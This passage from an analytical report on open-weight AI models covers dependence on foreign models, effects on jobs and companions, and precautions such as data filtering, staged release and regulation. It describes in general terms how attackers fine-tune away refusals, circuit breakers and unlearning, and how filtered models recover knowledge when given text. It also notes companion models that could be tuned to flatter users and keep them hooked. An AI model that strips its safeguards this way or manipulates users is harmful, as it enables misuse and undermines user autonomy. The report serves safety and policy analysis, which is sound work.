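A country can depend on foreign models in the same way. If a tax office uses a closed model from abroad, the provider's government could order the company to cut off access. It could not cut off access to a copy running on the tax office's own computers. But the office would still depend on foreign developers for the next version, and its copy would fall behind as newer models improved.

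Many of the models that countries can download come from China. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Longpre and colleagues also put China ahead, but with a much smaller share of recent downloads, 17.1% compared with 15.8% for the United States. They counted image, speech and other models as well as language models, and more than half of the downloads they counted were of models from individuals and online groups that they did not assign to any country.

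Scientists show a similar preference. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models researchers name in their papers. Of the papers from 2026 that used a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight one, and Chinese models made up 60.5% of that open-weight use. About 27% of these papers therefore used Chinese open-weight models (0.44 × 0.605).

This gives Chinese developers some influence over foreign users, but less than a closed provider would have. The developers cannot switch off downloaded copies or read what users type into them. But because they choose the training data, any political slant in the weights reaches foreign users too, as it did with the DeepSeek model that repeated misleading Communist Party claims. The leading Chinese developers could also keep their next models closed, which would leave foreign users to find another supplier or keep using ageing weights.

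The World Economic Forum article recommends that countries build their own open-weight models. That would reduce reliance on China, but most countries would struggle to pay for a competitive model every year. A cheaper precaution is to make sure products can run on more than one model, which is easier when several models have public weights.

### Jobs

Employment can fall even when AI works as intended. If a translator can finish twice as much work in a day, her agency may take on more clients or employ fewer translators, depending on how much translation people want at the lower price. Bengio and colleagues report that AI typically raises productivity on particular tasks by 20% to 60% in controlled studies and by 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments.

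By December 2025, AI had not visibly changed total employment. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect. The effects were clearer in particular occupations. Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

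Young people seem to have been affected most. In the United States, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell among younger workers but held steady or rose among older ones. British firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. One explanation is that AI takes over the simpler tasks in a job. If AI writes a law firm's first drafts, the remaining work requires more experience, so the firm may pay each lawyer more but hire fewer beginners. If AI takes over the expert tasks instead, more people can do the job and wages tend to fall. But other causes, such as a general slowdown in hiring, could also affect beginners most.

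None of these studies appears to separate open-weight models from closed ones. Most estimate exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do, and do not record which model a firm uses. The early effects on writers followed the release of ChatGPT, a closed service, so those effects did not require open weights.

Open weights could still add to the effect by making AI cheaper. *State of AI* compares models on OpenRouter and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only about 0.5% to 0.7% more use. If that relationship held for larger differences, a model that cost 87% less would get about 10% to 14% more use. The response to price is probably stronger than this, because expensive models are usually better and the comparison does not adjust for quality. The data also leave out firms that have not yet bought AI because of its price.

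Open weights could affect jobs even if they cost as much to use as hosted models. A hospital that is not allowed to send patients' records to another company can automate its clerical work only by running a model on its own machines. Open weights would therefore allow the automation of some jobs that hosted models could not automate. One way to isolate the effect of open release would be to compare such workplaces with similar ones that can use hosted models.

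### Autonomy and AI companions

People can lose skills by relying on a tool that works well. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of using it. In another study, with 666 participants, those who used AI tools more heavily tended to report weaker habits of critical thinking. This does not show that AI caused the difference, because people who dislike difficult thinking may use AI more.

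A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence of over-reliance. Its 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Other researchers found that a chatbot that helps people write can shift their opinions towards the ones it suggests.

Several studies link heavy use of AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional conversation, to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Other studies find that these chatbots relieve loneliness or have no measurable effect. Lonely people may also seek out companions, so the link does not show whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing to use companions were enjoyment and curiosity.

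OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people. About 0.07%, or 490,000, show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. These figures do not show that ChatGPT caused the problems. Nobody can collect similar figures for AI companions that run on private computers.

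Open weights could strengthen or weaken human autonomy. A person who runs her own AI companion can keep it when a company changes or withdraws its product, and no company can redesign it to hold her attention longer. But no provider can notice if she is in danger, and a downstream developer could fine-tune a model to be as flattering and hard to leave as possible. Skill loss should depend much more on how people use AI than on who holds the weights. Cheaper AI might increase reliance because more products would include it, but the studies of reliance and companions that Bengio and colleagues describe do not measure this or compare open-weight models with closed ones.

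### Privacy, energy and the research divide

Open weights let users protect the data they give a model by running it on their own computers, but can harm the privacy of people whose details were in the training data. Models sometimes memorise parts of that data. A closed provider that learns its model is revealing someone's home address can block the answer, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies it does not run. There is little evidence on how often either effect occurs.

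The effect on energy use is also mixed. Many developers can build on one pre-training run instead of each doing their own. Meta estimated that training its four Llama 3 models emitted the equivalent of 11,380 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and developers who build on those models do not have to repeat that training. People also share compressed versions of open models, which need less memory and computing power. Among popular models on Hugging Face, compressed versions rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. But cheaper AI encourages people to use more of it, and a private computer may use more energy on each answer than a data centre that handles many requests together. Without records of how much people use private copies, researchers cannot work out total energy use.

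The evidence on the global divide in AI research more clearly favours open release. Bengio and colleagues warn that communities in low-resource regions could miss out on AI's benefits without public weights. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* reports that 87.2% of 2026 research papers that used several model families included at least one open-weight family. However, researchers who compare many models may not rely mainly on the open ones.

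People who can download a model's weights may still lack the computers to run it and the data used to train it. Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of downloaded models rose from 827 million weights in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few users with powerful machines had moved to very large models, while most still used small ones. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. A university with one ordinary graphics card can therefore study a small open-weight model in detail, but it often cannot check what data the model was trained on, and it cannot run a model as large as Kimi K3.

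## Precautions and rules for open-weight releases

Developers can do the most to make an open-weight model safer before they publish it. After that, further precautions are up to the websites that host the files, governments, and organisations that can block an attack, such as banks and DNA suppliers. Most available precautions address malicious use. A few also reduce malfunctions, and hardly any affect systemic risks.

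### Filtering the training data

An attacker can train away a model's refusals, but its answers still depend on what it has learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing dangerous material from the training data would protect a model better than refusals do. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological weapons.

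The filter had two stages. A program searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and passed more than 90% of the documents immediately. A small language model then classified the rest as dangerous or ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set.

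The researchers then tested the models on harmless facts that someone working on biological weapons would also need. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version that did not show the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

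To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text in up to 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The models learned some of the missing biology but still performed well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after pre-training, failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

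The attack took only 17 hours on two specialised chips, so a determined group could run it for longer. Good training text may be harder to get than computing time. The dataset used in the attack came from a group that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble.

Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text, prevented this. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the text.

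The co-leaders of the study have drawn different lessons from it. In a University of Oxford news release, Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Kyle O'Brien (2026) has become more doubtful. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture" and that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. In 2025 he had thought that a model would add little if someone had to supply it with the facts, because that person could read them directly. A year later, he found that AI agents sped up his programming enormously, even though he already knew how to program.

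O'Brien's later view fits the evidence better. The experiment revealed the weakness, and more capable models make better use of the text they receive. The models in the study were also small, had no training as chatbots and answered only short written questions. Filtering still makes an attack slower and more expensive, which could stop a lone amateur.

Filtering training data does little to prevent malfunctions, because a model does not need rare facts to flatter its users or invent a court case. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. Filtering is also a weak defence against fake sexual images of real people, since an abuser can add what was filtered out by fine-tuning the model on photographs of the victim.

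### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Facts about how a particular virus spreads appear in a small share of training documents, so a developer can remove them without losing much else. Hacking, however, depends on general programming skill. A model that can find the bug that crashes a payment system can use the same skill to find one that lets an intruder in. Few developers would remove that skill, because programming is one of the main things customers pay for.

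The weakness to supplied information also matters more in hacking, because an attacker often has the target program and can give it to the model, which can try an exploit, see whether it works and try again. O'Brien has said that hacking is plausibly difficult to separate from ordinary programming, though he notes that he had expected the same of biology.

Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from the training text and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, but kept general programming material, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's internal hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Nobody outside the company has verified the results.

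Other scores suggest that considerable skill remains. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in the July tests by UK AISI and CAISI, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% in a table, apparently Moonshot's own, in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Different test conditions may explain part of the increase. IT之家 also reports that Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further. If so, filtering the new data could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned.

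Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By the scores in the table, it succeeded, because three closed models scored between 83% and 100% on ExploitBench. But a criminal who uses a closed model must get past its hosted safeguards, so other open-weight models are an equally important baseline. K3.1 Pro scored 20 points higher than GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. On Moonshot's internal test, it scored about 5 points lower than DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, while an unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than V4.1 Flash. Filtering may therefore have reduced the marginal risk of the release, but how much depends on which test better reflects real attacks.

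### Safeguards that resist alteration

Developers can also try to make a finished model's safeguards hard to remove, but these methods did poorly in the durability tests described earlier. One method, unlearning, trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues cite evidence that it mostly hides the knowledge. Attackers have recovered it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

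Users who mean no harm can disable safeguards such as circuit breaking by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. Combining the two methods worked better against some attacks than either method alone.

A newer idea is to train a model so that a dangerous skill sits in a separate group of weights, which the developer leaves out of the published version. Researchers have shown this only in small models. Others propose encrypting the weights so that the model runs only with the developer's authorisation, but nobody has demonstrated this on models as large as the leading ones. Users would also lose much of the independence that makes open weights attractive.

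Some developers publish a guard model, a second model that checks requests and answers for danger, as Alibaba did with Qwen3Guard in 2025. Guard models are more useful against malfunctions and casual abuse than against determined attackers, because a shop that wants a safe customer service chatbot has good reason to run one, but a criminal can choose not to.

### Worst-case tests and staged release

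Before publishing a model, developers can test it without its safeguards, as OpenAI did by fine-tuning gpt-oss for harmful uses. Tse and colleagues propose that developers also test other alterations, such as editing the weights directly or merging the model with another, and repeat the tests after any important change to the training data, the model's tools or the release plan.

Tse and colleagues think such tests put a tighter upper limit on what an attacker could achieve. O'Brien and colleagues say their own attacks give only a lower limit, which is the safer interpretation because someone may later find a better attack. Tests of altered models could reveal dangerous behaviour by agents as well as skills useful to criminals. But they reduce risk only if the developer is willing to delay or cancel the release after a bad result.

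In a staged release, the developer first offers the model on its own servers and publishes the weights later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks, according to TechInformed. Moonshot then published the weights.

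Offering a model on hosted servers before releasing its weights also helps with malfunctions. If early customers find that the model invents drug doses, the developer can correct it before anyone has a private copy. Security teams can use the same period to search their own software for flaws, but 11 days is much less than the months they have when open models lag behind closed ones, and the protection ends when the weights are released.

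Developers can instead let only approved people download the weights. This gives researchers most of what they need, but if one approved user leaks the weights, the release becomes open.

### Hosting platforms, incident reports and DNA suppliers

Tse and colleagues think the natural place for controls on public weights is the sites that distribute them, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope. A platform could check the identity of people who download the most capable models and delete versions without safeguards. These measures would be most effective against abuse that depends on a public website, such as the trade in models of real people on Civitai, and would have little effect on files that criminals exchange privately.

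Platforms could also help with malfunctions by warning the users of every variant when someone finds a flaw in the base model. They would first have to know which variants came from that model. Researchers can estimate this by comparing weights, or developers can put a hidden mark in the weights before release. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat both methods with some effort, but a company that built a product on a faulty model usually has no reason to try.

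Incident reports are useful for malfunctions because developers cannot see how people use private copies. If a hospital's copy starts mixing up two medicines, the developer and other hospitals will learn about it only if someone there reports it. Victims can also report malicious use, which criminals will not report themselves. Tse and colleagues suggest sharing these reports across the industry. If a model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous after publication, the remaining response is to strengthen defences elsewhere.

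Screening DNA orders is one such defence. A supplier compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who is ordering it. These checks apply whether the customer got advice from an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook.

A defence such as screening DNA orders can reduce the marginal risk of an open release without changing the model. As an invented example, suppose that 10 people a year try to order dangerous DNA and that a release raises the number to 20. Without screening, the release adds 10 successful orders a year. If suppliers stop 90% of attempts, it adds one. Screening fails if a customer can find a supplier that does not check, and it cannot stop an attack that requires no ordered DNA.

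Other threats need different defences, such as faster software updates against hacking and digital signatures that prove a recording is genuine. These measures would do little to help young workers who cannot find a first job. Governments would have to address that problem through employment and education policy, whether or not model weights are public.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, is a method for deciding which of these precautions a release needs. It adapts an earlier framework for advanced AI, which assumed that the developer would keep control of the model. They consider four dimensions together:

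- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will use the model, and who can oversee it.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from malicious users to human error.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that would make the harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover.

The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of it society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that amount. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year, after banks and hospitals have improved their defences.

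Tse and colleagues set stricter triggers for open-weight models for three reasons. First, an open-weight model can end up in places with no oversight. Second, the developer cannot choose who uses it, and users range from amateurs to groups with nearly as much money and skill as the developer. Third, the developer has to judge the model by what the most skilled users could make it do, whereas a provider can judge a hosted model with its safeguards in place.

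Suppose a developer decides that a hosted model needs extra precautions once it scores 70 on a hacking test. If skilled attackers could add 12 points to an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, the developer should take precautions once the unaltered version scores 58. Tse and colleagues give no such numbers, and the right margin would vary with the model and the threat.

The result places a model in one of three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model with ordinary documentation and follow-up if altered versions would also be acceptably safe. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a restricted or staged release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer suspends the release and assesses the model again.

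The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open-weight releases. In that zone, the earlier framework relied on identity checks, content filters and oversight of use for hosted models, and all three stop working once someone downloads the weights. Staged release only postpones the problem unless something improves in the meantime, such as the safeguards or society's defences.

The framework also leaves much to judgement. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh the four dimensions as a whole but give them no formula, so two companies could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is especially difficult to judge because it varies so much between countries. A rich country may be able to absorb a risk that would overwhelm a poor one, but people in both can download the same model weights.

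### The law in the EU, the United States and China

The EU's AI Act gives open-source models a partial exemption. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets others use, change and share it, and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act requires of other developers for regulators and downstream developers, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models whose licences restrict their use, such as Meta's Llama, probably do not qualify.

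A model loses the exemption if it has "systemic risk" as the EU defines it, a category that mostly covers the most capable models. Its developer must then evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are public. Anyone who alters a model enough to significantly change its abilities or risks becomes legally responsible as a provider.

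These duties are harder to fulfil for an open-weight model because the developer cannot monitor private copies. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice acknowledges this and puts more weight on safeguards before release and on telling downstream developers about risks.

The United States has moved from reporting requirements towards promoting open-weight models. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of advanced models to report to the government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That July, *Beyond the Binary* found no enforceable American rules specifically for open-weight models, only voluntary guidance. The Department of Energy has since started the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which promotes such models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to expand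 the initiative. He also mentions that some AI safety experts predict open-weight models will be banned "before too long".

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but they deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. A national standards committee, TC260, has called on model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify forbidden uses.

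In October 2026, China proposed stricter export controls. The draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to The Indian Express. It is unclear whether publishing the weights of a general-purpose model that can do either would count as an export. If it did, the rules could stop Chinese companies from publishing some of their best models.

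### What developers did before their 2026 releases

The law requires little in most places, so precautions depend largely on each company. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such efforts remain voluntary. A company may also fail to follow its own framework. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its framework.

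Two Chinese developers took visible precautions with their leading models in 2026:

| Model | Main precautions | Time before the weights were public |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Hosted launch first; tests by UK AISI and CAISI | 11 days planned |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Tests by vetted security partners, then wider access, then the weights | Two-week delay announced |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Filtered cybersecurity data; hosted launch first | 12 days |

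Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 5 November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Filtering the model's training data was a more substantial precaution than delaying the release, because the effect of filtering lasts after people download the model. But the filtering addressed only hacking, and the company checked the result itself.

These releases are better than is typical in Paskov and colleagues' review. O'Brien thinks open-weight developers are only beginning to invest in filtering, the simplest precaution, and have neglected the research needed for stronger ones. A company that does invest gains little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model without safeguards.

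### Would strict rules help closed companies or move releases abroad?

Safety tests are a larger burden for small developers than for large ones. A $2 million set of tests would add 1% to the cost of a $200 million model but 40% to the cost of a $5 million one. Strict rules could therefore push small developers out of the market and leave customers dependent on a few closed providers.

One answer is to apply the costly rules only to the most capable models. The EU's exemption roughly does this, and Tse and colleagues recommend light measures for models well below the frontier. Companies that can afford to train a leading model can usually afford to test it. O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1% to the computing power needed.

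Stricter triggers for open-weight models could also put their developers at a commercial disadvantage, because a closed company could sell access to a skill that a competitor was not allowed to publish. The triggers would then protect the closed company's profits as well as the public. Regulators could limit this advantage by reviewing the triggers regularly and relaxing them as defences improve, but closed companies would still benefit in the meantime.

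Hedlin makes the other main objection, that an American ban would leave the world's open-weight models to China. People everywhere, including American criminals, could still download the Chinese models. He would rather the government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set performance and safety standards. He also suggests sharing new safeguards with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

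He is right that one country cannot remove open-weight models from the world by banning its own. But developers do not always move abroad to escape restrictions, and China, the main foreign alternative, is considering export controls. Moonshot and Z.ai have already accepted some delay and loss of performance. If both governments required similar tests before publication, a developer would gain less by moving to the other country.

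Hedlin's proposal would also help honest users more than it would hinder criminals. A hospital that could choose a safe and capable American model might suffer fewer malfunctions, and countries would depend less on Chinese developers. But a criminal could still download whichever model had the weakest safeguards, so the American investment would reduce malicious use only if developers elsewhere adopted the same protections.
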